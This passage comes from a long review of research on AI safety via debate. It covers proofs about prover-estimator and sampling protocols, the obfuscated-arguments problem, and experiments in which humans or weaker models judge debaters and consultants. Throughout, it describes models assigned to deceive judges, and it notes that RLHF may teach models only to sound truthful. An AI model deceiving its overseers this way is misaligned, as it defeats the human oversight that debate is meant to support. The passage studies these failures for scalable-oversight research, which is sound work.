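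Each of those debates can end with a question to a person, so a single answer can require a lot of human judgement. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one such question, but the debaters would have to work through all 9.5 billion claims. If Bob accepted arguments as delicate as 50 papers out of 99, with ρ at 50, his chance would fall to 1 in 312.5 million.

Honesty is now a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other does. Bob's sampling works against every possible Alice, so he doesn't have to adapt to a particular one, as he does in a Stackelberg equilibrium. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. Their guarantee also covers the worst case, because every false answer carries the same minimum risk of exposure. The earlier theorem allowed Bob to do badly on some questions if he did well on average. In the July revision, Brown-Cohen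 and colleagues wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary, but three months later Li and colleagues contradicted this for the same class of problems.

### No need for a clever opponent

Bob now only needs to understand how the argument fits together and choose at random, without knowing anything about the papers. For a majority vote, a short computer program could do both. The central claim in 2018 was that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, but the new protocol involves no refutation. Instead, Bob samples claims, and a person eventually looks at one that may be false.

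This brings the protocol close to the single-prover method of Chen and colleagues. Li and colleagues show that for a single split, the robustness Chen's method requires is a special case of Li's condition. But Chen's method assumes that everyone knows the whole computation in advance, while in the debate protocol Alice can make up her splits as the debate goes on.

Li and colleagues prove that even a cleverer Bob cannot do better than random sampling if he can learn about human judgement only by asking for individual judgements. They treat Bob and the judge as one checker who can see the whole argument and ask about m of the claims at the bottom. Suppose the checker correctly accepts Alice's answer. They show that there is another possible world where people would judge some of the bottom claims differently, making her answer wrong, but the checker has at most an m/ρ^d chance of asking about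 any of the changed claims. If the checker misses them all, it sees the same thing in both worlds and gives the same verdict.

If ρ is 4 and the argument has five levels, a checker that asks a hundred questions would be able to tell the two worlds apart less than 10% of the time. It needs about 820 questions to be right at least 90% of the time in both worlds. The proof assumes that the claims at the bottom level are all different and that every split in the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Under those conditions, no other set of rules can do much better than the sampling protocol.

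To do better, Bob would need to know something about how people judge. For example, if a person's verdict on one paper reliably indicated what they would say about twenty similar ones, he could learn more from each question than the proof allows. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read human judgement like the code of a program. They suggest looking for a weaker assumption, or for a way to use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

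### Completeness or soundness?

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the 2025 protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. In the comments, Barnes said the technical work impressed her, but she did not think the paper should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts. She also found "Avoiding Obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading and expected the wording to change, but the 2026 revision kept the title.

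The defence of the stability condition is that Brown-Cohen and colleagues need it only for completeness, so that honest debaters can win, and not for soundness. If an argument is unstable, a good Bob can still stop a dishonest Alice from benefiting, so they describe stability as a requirement for usefulness, not safety. Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving on related problems, asked Barnes whether she had already known that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness. He suggested that most people familiar with the problem had not known this, and that the paper should change their views significantly.

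Barnes replied that she had always thought of obfuscated arguments as a completeness problem, since a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She thought the new protocol did not solve the examples in her 2020 post.

In the RSA-2048 example, one mistake would ruin either the liar's case that the number has no factors or the honest proof that it does, so both arguments are unstable. But only a mistake in the proof would be easy to find. The stability condition excludes both arguments because it considers only how the conclusion depends on the parts, not how easily anyone can check them. Barnes would like a protocol that can use the difference in how easy mistakes are to find, so that judges could also trust long, fragile arguments when the debaters know where to look for mistakes.

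Barnes has the stronger argument on whether the 2020 problem is solved, because the judge's old dilemma about long, fragile arguments remains, and the protocol handles it by withholding belief from them. The protocol does improve on ignoring suspicious arguments, since Alice can win with a long argument without writing it all out, provided the argument is stable. It also makes precise which arguments Bob can safely doubt.

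This is safe in the narrow sense that dishonest debaters gain nothing. But on questions that have only fragile arguments, honest debaters gain almost nothing either. A developer who needs an answer to such a question would have to do without one or train the system another way.

Irving's replies to Barnes were mostly about experiments. He thought the experiments run since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and he wanted more studies with human participants and new sets of questions designed to expose the problem. Barnes asked for well-trained judges and a standard that required debate to give the right answer with very high reliability, not merely to beat a baseline.

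### Training a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* (2026), presented at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), reports what they describe as the first complete attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate. Both debaters began as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters, tiny by 2026 standards. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Two stronger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the final claims instead of people. Each claim was checked several times and decided by majority verdict.

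Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every round of debates and the prover after every fifth, for up to a hundred rounds, so that the estimator could keep up with the prover, as the theory requires. They trained the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its stated probability and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). Giving a false claim a 90% chance of being true scores 0.81. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for finding sub-claims on which the estimator was wrong and for splits that led to correct answers. For comparison, the design included a model that answers directly and an ordinary debate in which the opponent chooses what to attack.

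Guan and Hou also ran debates on 300 questions without training. The Brier scores varied widely, and a few were a perfect zero, but only because the estimator had given no valid probability to score. A model that often fails to give a valid probability is poorly suited to the estimator's role.

Guan and Hou found that, with training, the protocol "consistently fails to elicit truthful or robust reasoning". The debaters either learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that conveyed no useful information. They conclude that a game can have an honest equilibrium that ordinary training does not reach, and argue that the models' small size does not fully explain the failure.

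The first conclusion is plausible, and it matters because the theorem doesn't cover how to reach the equilibrium. The claim about size is harder to support with debaters of a single size. The theorem requires a prover that can answer its own sub-claims, and a billion-parameter model may not be able to do that for a passage of several thousand words. The prover also had at most twenty updates to learn from.

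The experiment also departs from the theory on stability, which concerns how strongly a conclusion depends on its parts. Guan and Hou represent stability by repeating the checks on the final claims, which makes the verdicts less noisy but doesn't change that dependence. If a prover splits "this answer is right" into five statements that must all be true, the argument is just as fragile however many times the judge checks each one. The result is therefore weak evidence against the theorem's conditions and somewhat better evidence that training won't easily produce them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had called the design of a working training experiment the central empirical question, so the result belongs under *left open*.

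Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be easier to learn in training, which an experiment could test. If they are right, models that fail at prover-estimator debate should do better under the sampling protocol. The comparison would have to account for the fact that sampling removes most of what the estimator had to learn.

### Is stability just another name for the easy cases?

Some reasons to want stable arguments have nothing to do with debate. Researchers who combine many scientific studies usually drop each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes, and they distrust a conclusion that depends on a single study. Chen and colleagues, working separately at MIT, defend their similar condition by arguing that human judgement is error-prone, so an answer that depends on every judgement being right would not mean much. Complexity theorists had also studied fractional block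 sensitivity for other problems years before anyone applied it to debate.

However, Barnes and Christiano had already exempted robust arguments from the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, because a judge can test them by random checks. The stability condition describes almost exactly the arguments for which random checks work, and Li and colleagues' protocol consists of random checks. The condition therefore restates the 2020 exemption much more precisely. Under the four labels, this revision accommodates obfuscated arguments but predicts nothing about them.

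The precision is still useful because Bob can calculate ρ from Alice's split and her stated answers before anyone knows whether those answers are true. The lower bound also shows that the condition was not chosen for convenience, since any protocol that uses human judgement only by querying it has the same limit. In Lakatos's story about polyhedra, finding this condition would correspond to discovering which solids can be stretched flat, not just listing the ones that have caused trouble.

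Nobody can calculate whether a question has a stable argument before someone finds one. Pfau proposed testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof and the judge cannot. A dishonest debater could describe a different, correct proof, so the honest debater would have to argue about what is natural or usual in the subject. Pfau wasn't sure what would count as independent evidence in that case.

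Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that important questions divide into two kinds. Mathematical claims depend on every step, but a proof checker such as Lean could verify them. Scientific claims rest on noisy evidence and may have stable arguments. A law with a thousand clauses fits neither kind, because one badly worded clause can ruin it, and judging the wording takes a human rather than a proof checker. Large programs often have the same structure.

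## Debates about a text the judge cannot see

While theorists were revising the rules of debate, other researchers tested much simpler debates on people and language models. Several of the best-known trials used *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of multiple-choice questions about texts averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The question writers had read the whole text. People in a hurry could answer only half of the questions, while people with enough time got 93.5% right.

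Many of the texts are old science fiction stories. One question is what an alien ship in such a story is mainly concerned about. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters, whom the story never mentions. A writer defending the wrong answer can still quote the passage about how displeased the masters would be with damaged passengers, and add that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. This may convince someone who hasn't read the story, though anyone who has can tell that it is wrong.

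Samuel Bowman of New York University co-authored the question set and all four studies described below, two of which found no benefit from debate. The positive and negative results therefore come from overlapping groups of researchers.

### Arguments that made no difference

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for an answer. Each argument was up to 500 characters long and came with one to three short snippets from the story. The published collection has 2,944 arguments, one for each side of 1,472 questions.

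The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk. They had access to the whole story for 90 seconds, far too little time to read it. Three workers judged each question under each of three conditions: the story alone, the story with both writers' snippets, and the story with the snippets and the arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the snippets, so adding the arguments did not help. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments. Workers who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than those who reported ignoring them.

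Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because neither writer had replied to the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of counter-arguments. In the example of the alien ship, the new writer points out that there are no bounty hunters in the story. This time the judges were 16 freelancers, the better half of a group of 32 in a pilot, and they had up to five minutes for each judgement. They could also abstain. At first the bonuses made it worthwhile to abstain when less than 60% sure, and later when less than 75% sure. The results after the counter-arguments were:

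| When to abstain | What judges saw | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, leaving out abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% sure | Story and snippets | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Below 60% sure | Story, snippets and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Below 75% sure | Story and snippets | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Below 75% sure | Story, snippets and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

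Arguments made judges slightly less accurate or made no difference, and the effect was not statistically significant. Bad writing probably doesn't explain this, because two people rated a sample of the arguments from 1 to 10 and gave them an average above 7, with higher scores for arguments for the right answer than for the wrong one. Adding a reply was the obvious fix after the first failure, but it didn't work. Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate might still help with other tasks, such as highly technical ones, but not with reading comprehension.

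### Hiding the story

The first positive result came a year later, from reading comprehension. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) kept the questions but hid the story from the judge. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges: twelve undergraduates from the university's debating team, six members of the research team, and one master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years.

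Each debater had an assigned answer and could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters quoted from the story. The website highlighted real quotations, so the judge knew that they were genuine. Because liars tended to take longer, it showed the judge the latest speeches only when both were ready. After each round the judge could ask questions, stated how likely each answer was, and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was

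log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who gave up at the start and said 50% would score −1. One who was 90% sure of the right answer after two extra rounds would score about −0.25. The penalty for extra rounds kept judges from prolonging a debate until they had seen most of the story.

The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. The consultant could write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that judges had as much to read in each round as in a debate. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training chatbots. In this method, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers that they rate highly. If raters can't tell whether an answer is true, the model may only learn to sound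 truthful.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, which covered roughly a hundred questions, and in 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and a rough 95% interval calculated from these numbers runs from about zero to about 20 percentage points. Michael and colleagues began the consultancies in June 2023, four months after the debates, and some of the participants had changed by then. Adjusting for who was judging left the result barely significant (p = 0.049).

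Debate's advantage also depends on how often consultants lie. Dishonest consultants fooled judges 40% of the time. Since judges were right in 74% of all consultancies, they must have been right in about 88% of the honest ones. If only one consultant in ten had been dishonest and judges had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been about 85%, slightly higher than in the debates. Debate therefore helps here by protecting judges from consultants who often mislead, and a developer whose models were already mostly honest would gain less from it.

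Debates took less effort to judge, though. They were 68% as long as consultancies and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, or fewer than a thousand characters. Judges found consultancies considerably harder to judge because they could not tell whether a consultant was hiding something.

Michael and colleagues also replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and kept human judges. Debate did not help the judges, who were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 was poor at defending wrong answers. When it was a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and 74% if it defended the right one. It was also a poor advocate in general, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

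### GPT-4-Turbo against itself

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better debates out of language models within three months. Their main debater was GPT-4-Turbo with "best-of-16" sampling. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy, which could not see the story, picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Debates lasted three rounds, in which both sides wrote at the same time and used no more than 150 words per argument. A program marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the story's words exactly.

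Khan and colleagues trained 30 human judges and kept 21 of them. They chose judges by how well they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts, because choosing the most accurate ones would have used the right answers. These judges made 953 judgements about 47 questions. Model judges, the best of which was also GPT-4-Turbo, answered the same questions:

| | Human judges | Model judges |
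|---|---|---|
| No help at all | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

With human judges, debate beat consultancy both when judges only read the finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions along the way (p = 0.048). The 60% figure is less directly comparable because it comes from a separate batch of 24 questions. The 953 judgements are also less evidence than they seem, because about twenty concern each question. Debate also did better than consultancy in a larger test with model judges and 400 questions.

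Before the final test, Khan and colleagues spent five weeks trying out prompts, models and argument lengths on seven batches of questions. That much adjustment could easily produce a combination that did well by luck, which is the danger of overfitting that Hitchcock and Sober describe. But the final test used new questions, and debate had also beaten consultancy in every earlier batch that tested both. Human accuracy in ordinary debates ranged from 86% to 92% across these batches.

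Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time in their physics debates, and a single human judge in Khan's main test narrowly missed that. Combining up to six judges, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. Another option is to ignore uncertain verdicts. In debates where the judge could not question the debaters, leaving out verdicts below 75% confidence kept 65% of the test questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman accepts that many debates will end without a clear verdict, as long as the confident verdicts are right. He was less satisfied with the debates between people, where judges still confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions after months of practice.

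### What changed between failure and success

The designs of the four studies differed in many ways:

| | Parrish, one turn | Parrish, two turns | Michael | Khan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | Up to 5 minutes | Quotations only | Quotations only |
| Exchange | One argument each | Argument and counter-argument | 2.7 rounds on average | 3 rounds |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly student debaters | GPT-4-Turbo |
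| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 chosen freelancers | The same people as the debaters | 21 chosen annotators, and models |
| Baseline | Story and snippets without arguments | Story and snippets without arguments | Consultancy | Consultancy, and no help |

So much changed at once that nobody can say for certain which change turned a null result into a positive one, though later tests make some explanations less likely. Parrish's writers also took their snippets from the story, so genuine quotations were not new. Khan's human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions, so the questions probably didn't matter much.

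Parrish and Michael both thought that longer exchanges might help. But when Khan and colleagues let GPT-4-Turbo debate for up to six rounds, model judges did best after one or two. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) also found that, with trained debaters, judges were equally accurate after one turn and two. Longer debates may still help human judges. In Michael's debates, a quarter of the judges' mistakes came when they had stopped after the first round, before anyone could reply to a lie. Neither Michael nor Khan experimentally varied the number of rounds with human judges.

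That leaves the hidden story, the debaters' skill and the baseline as the main possible explanations. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges with 90 seconds to skim the story may have learned more from it than from the arguments, and so gave the arguments little attention. Without the story, judges have to rely on the debaters. The debaters' skill probably mattered too, since debate brought no gain with GPT-4 debating in Michael's study but did with an improved model in Khan's.

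The baseline changed between these studies. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help a judge who already has quotations from both sides. Michael and Khan asked whether two opposed debaters help more than one possibly dishonest consultant, which is an easier test to pass. Khan and colleagues also ran debates in which GPT-4-Turbo could only quote the story, without adding arguments. Model judges were much more accurate in these debates than in the ordinary ones, so the arguments in Khan's debates would also have failed Parrish's test, at least with model judges. In both Parrish's and Khan's studies, judges benefited from short extracts chosen by two opponents, but the opponents' own prose did not make them more accurate.

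### Which changes came from 2018?

Hiding the story from the judge brought the experiments closer to the original proposal, so it is not a clear case of changing the test to rescue debate from Parrish's result. Irving and colleagues had expected some questions to involve more material than a judge could take in, such as a ten-billion-pixel photograph or the whole internet, and proposed letting debaters reveal small parts of it. Their experiment with handwritten digits already used debaters who knew more than the judge rather than debaters who reasoned better. Parrish's studies departed from this by showing judges the story, even if only briefly.

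Irving and colleagues also stated a condition: "Debate only works if this revealed context cannot be a lie". They explained that debating whether a coin landed heads is pointless if nobody ever shows the coin. Khan and colleagues tested something close to this by removing the quotations and leaving only the arguments. Judges became less accurate because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Irving and colleagues had predicted this result, although most people would have expected it.

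Using several rounds also goes back to 2018, and Irving and Askell explained in 2019 why debaters need to be good at lying. The consultancy baseline took its present form later, after Parrish's experiments failed, though Barnes and colleagues had planned something similar for their physics debates. It is a reasonable baseline if the alternative to debate is asking a model that may be deceptive. But Michael's study added it partway through, so the headline comparison was not part of the original design.

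Parrish's null results count as *left open*. Irving and colleagues had said that experiments would have to show whether debate works in a given setting, and they never claimed that one or two rounds would help a judge with the story in front of them. Michael's positive result was *predicted*, but the prediction was not risky because, as with the missing quotations, most people would also expect a judge to do better after hearing both sides than after hearing one side that may be lying.

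### Do better persuaders favour the truth?

More skilled liars might fool judges more often, so debate could get worse as AI systems improve. The central claim of "AI safety via debate" (2018), that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, suggests the opposite.

Michael and colleagues had predicted that greater skill would make debates more accurate and consultancies less accurate, based on the mistakes judges made. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, which should happen less often with better debaters. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant, which should happen more often with better consultants. The averages for GPT-4 and for people fit this prediction, but the differences between them were too small to be conclusive.

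Khan and colleagues tested the idea with a tournament between 20 debaters. These were four language models with different amounts of best-of-N sampling or with a step in which the model revised its argument after criticism. Each debater received an Elo rating, the system used for ranking chess players:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

A debater with a 200-point lead should therefore win about 76% of the time. Khan and colleagues computed these ratings from the judge's preferences alone. They then used the right answers to give each debater two more ratings, one for defending the right answer and one for defending the wrong one. When a model debates a copy of itself, the gap between these two ratings determines how often the judge is right. A gap of zero means 50% accuracy, and a 200-point gap in favour of the right answer means about 76%.

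The gap between the two sides grew with the debater's overall rating, so skill did not help both equally. Khan and colleagues then ran debates between copies of the same model on 400 other questions, and judges reached more accurate verdicts when the debaters were more persuasive. This held for three different model judges. With consultants, judges became less accurate as persuasiveness increased.

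This is the closest any of these studies comes to supporting the central claim, and it is more impressive because Michael and colleagues had predicted it. They had attributed GPT-4's failure to a lack of skill or to their own prompting. This explanation implied that better debaters would do better, and Khan and colleagues found that they did. Without that prediction, the explanation could have been an excuse of the kind Lakatos associated with degenerating programmes. The prediction already had some support from an unfinished Anthropic project, described in Bowman's talk, in which judges also became more accurate as debaters improved.

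Models trained to be helpful and honest are often reluctant to lie. Khan and colleagues found that debaters with the wrong answer sometimes conceded, which made the judge's job easy. They reduced this by using the most tempting wrong answer for each question. The consultancy results also suggest that reluctance is not the whole explanation. The same kind of sampling made dishonest consultants, who had no opponent, better at fooling judges, but adding an opponent changed the outcome.

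It is less clear that refutation was responsible. The more persuasive debaters used more verified quotations and fewer invented ones. If a story contains better evidence for the right answer than for the wrong one, a debater who is good at finding quotations will gain more from that skill when defending the right answer, even if nobody refutes anything. That would explain why model judges did well after a single round, when neither side had seen the other's argument. It would also fit the human judges' mistakes. In two-thirds of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, and in about a quarter, that debater had failed to answer the opponent properly. Khan's ratings compare defending a false answer with defending a true one, whereas the central claim compares lying with refuting a lie.

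There is also less evidence from human judges. Khan and colleagues tested them with GPT-4-Turbo (rated 141) as the main debater and with two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5 (rated −60). Judges were less accurate with both weaker debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo. But they were about equally accurate with the two weaker ones, even though a 139-point gap means that Claude should beat GPT-3.5 in about 69% of debates. Evidently, arguments that persuade a model judge don't always persuade a person.

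The debaters in these experiments were under mild pressure to win. Choosing the best of 16 arguments is very different from training a model on millions of debates, and the benefit of sampling more arguments levelled off at about 16. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their student debaters may have missed a dishonest strategy strong enough to defeat debate.

### The protocols proved and the protocols tested

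Michael and colleagues published their experiment in November 2023, the same month that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published their theorems about doubly-efficient debate. The Brown-Cohen paper reported no experiments, and Michael's debates followed none of its rules.

In the theorems, debaters narrow a large argument down to one disputed step, and the judge decides the debate by checking that step. The experiments let debaters write whatever they like, and the judge forms an overall impression of the transcript. Khan and colleagues note this difference. Free-form debate has no rule that forces a liar to keep defending the same lie at ever smaller scales, as Alice had to do with her extra prime. Its success or failure therefore neither supports nor undermines the theorems.

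Michael and colleagues also dropped the rule that a debater caught lying should lose, because people make honest mistakes and judges can't always tell who lied. Judges usually punished obvious lies anyway. But in at least one debate, the debater with the right answer lied on purpose, believing it would help them win. The hope in 2018 was that both debaters would find honesty the best strategy. This case is a small piece of evidence against that, though the debater was still learning the game.

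When experimenters assign the answers, they can test whether the judge notices a falsehood, but not the most important hope for debate, that debaters who choose their own answers will learn to choose true ones. Michael and colleagues assigned sides deliberately because they wanted to know whether judges could find the right answer. Training might teach a system to stop defending false answers if it loses whenever it does so, but none of the results in these studies of QuALITY shows a system learning this.

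The questions also test the theory only lightly. In theory, debate is attractive mainly because it might settle questions whose full justification is too long for anyone to read. A QuALITY story takes less than an hour to read, and a debate usually needs less than a twentieth of the text. *L-Eval* (2023), a set of tests for models that read long texts, includes some of these stories and reports that extracting paragraphs was enough to answer most QuALITY questions. Michael and Khan both chose harder questions, but even these have fairly short arguments. Barnes and Christiano had exempted questions of this kind from the obfuscated arguments problem.

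So it is not surprising that Michael and colleagues saw no significant problem with obfuscated arguments. They point out that, unlike the physics debates, theirs let debaters quote the story and let the judge ask questions, and that harder questions might bring the problem back. Longer debates about the same stories would not be a better test. With up to 500 characters of quotation per round, the debaters could reveal an average story in about 55 rounds, and the judge could then ignore the debaters and read the story. Bowman says in his talk that the approach won't work if the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge. He adds that the 2018 proposal was meant to cover such cases, but that theorists need to solve other problems before anyone can put that part into practice.

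Guan and Hou's unsuccessful training runs, also on QuALITY, did at least use a version of a protocol that comes with theorems.

### Stories that newer models may know

The language models in Michael's and Khan's studies date from 2023 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Khan's result gives some reason to expect stronger debaters to do better on these questions, but repeating the test with newer model judges would be difficult. The stories are free on Project Gutenberg, and Michael and colleagues warned that a model judge might have seen them in training. In 2024, unaided model judges were right only 48% of the time, so they apparently did not remember the stories well enough to answer. A newer judge might remember them, and hiding the text from it would then achieve little.

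Hidden text is also only one way to represent an AI system surpassing its supervisor. A model may reason better than a person who has all the same documents, or may know something from its training that it cannot support with a quotation. Khan and colleagues had tried debates without hidden text before settling on QuALITY. GPT-4 debaters did not help a Claude 2 judge answer general-knowledge questions, and they did not help a GPT-4 judge on most tests. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which used newer models and hid nothing from the judges, found that debate helped people but had mixed effects on model judges.

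## Debates in which the judge lacks skill rather than information

Debate was mainly meant for a judge who has all the material and still cannot work out the answer. A quotation can help a judge who has not read the story, but it does little for this one. Experimenters can create this situation by showing everyone the same question and choosing a judge weaker than the debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did this at Google DeepMind in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, with language models in every role.

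### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine sets and reduced every question to two answers, one of them right.

| What the judge can see | Question sets |
|---|---|
| The question, but not the text behind it | QuALITY; BoolQ (Wikipedia articles); GPQA (very hard science questions) with an expert's explanation hidden from the judge |
| Everything the debaters can see | MMLU (school and college exams); GSM8K (school maths problems); PrOntoQA (artificial logic puzzles); TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions); GPQA without the explanation |
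| Everything, including images | MMMU (college-level questions with pictures) |

The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models. In each of three rounds, both debaters wrote simultaneously, and the model picked the most persuasive of four drafts for each. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Consultants argued once for each answer to every question, so they argued for the wrong answer exactly half the time.

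Debate beat consultancy on the questions with hidden text and on those without. But the judge could also answer with no help at all. Where the judge could see everything in the text questions, the comparison between debate and answering alone came out like this:

| Judge | Effect of debate |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
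| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Less accurate |

The result for GPT-3.5 would not be significant after a simple correction for testing four judges, which requires a p-value below 0.0125. On the questions with images, debate made no significant difference either (p = 0.11). When the text was hidden from the judges, debate helped all of them except Gemma 7B, but judges did best when they could read the text themselves.

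Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn from the debates and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had nothing to learn from copies of itself. That leaves GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the fairest judges to test, and from their results Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate helps slightly or not at all.

### Why consultancy is easier to beat

Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 84% of the visible-text questions correctly when it answered them directly. Half the consultants were assigned to defend the wrong answer, so consultancy discards most of the stronger model's knowledge, and debate can beat it just by discarding less of it. Direct answering is a stricter comparison, since a developer can always leave the debaters out.

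Kenton and colleagues also examined cases where the stronger model argues for the answer it would have chosen. They sorted their existing debates by whether the model's own answer was right. Consultants that had chosen the wrong answer persuaded the judge about as often as those that had chosen the right one. In debates, where an opponent defended the other answer, judges rejected wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected more of the right ones.

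Whether this trade improves overall accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong. If the model is right 84% of the time, a judge who loses one percentage point of accuracy on its right answers must gain more than five points on its wrong ones to be more accurate overall. On tasks with hidden text, judges were more accurate after consultancies of this kind than after debates. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did worse with debate. Kenton and colleagues still prefer debate as a source of training rewards, because a judge who accepts a model's mistakes will train the model to repeat them.

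Kenton and colleagues repeated Khan's tournament with five debaters. All five were more persuasive when they defended the right answer. But on questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, this advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's skill, and judges were about equally accurate whoever debated. The tournament also used only opening arguments, so debaters could not refute each other. Its results support the 2018 paper's central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, less than Khan's did.

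The judges' mistakes suggest why. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. In half of the 12 debates from TruthfulQA, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited its argument, as the liar did in OpenAI's iceberg debate.

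Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers train models to answer questions but seldom to judge debates, which would put debate at a disadvantage. They suggest training the judges a little. Their explanation is reasonable and testable, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

### When the critic knows more than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) changes the debate game so that a proposer writes a solution to a problem and a critic of equal strength chooses whether to agree with it. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, then decides whether the solution is correct. Neither debater has to defend an answer it considers wrong. In the consultancies used for comparison, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic.

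The first tests used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the set ARC-AGI-2. In June 2026 Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added competition mathematics. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions:

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
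|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
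| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

By their count, debate beats consultancy in five of the eight rows, but here too the choice of comparison matters. In mathematics, the gpt-oss judge did better after debates than after consultancies, but no better than when it saw only the solution. The consultant had persuaded the judge to accept wrong solutions, and debate only undid that harm. Compared with showing the judge only the solution, debate clearly helps in four rows and lowers the smallest judge's score in mathematics.

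A reader of the June post worried that macro-F1 favours debate because it penalises judges who accept too many solutions, as judges of consultancies tend to. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of incorrect ones rejected. The same five rows showed significant gains, from 5.8 to 14.3 percentage points. The gain also depends on the prompt. With a simpler instruction to the judge, debate's advantage on code for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 points of macro-F1 to 7.3.

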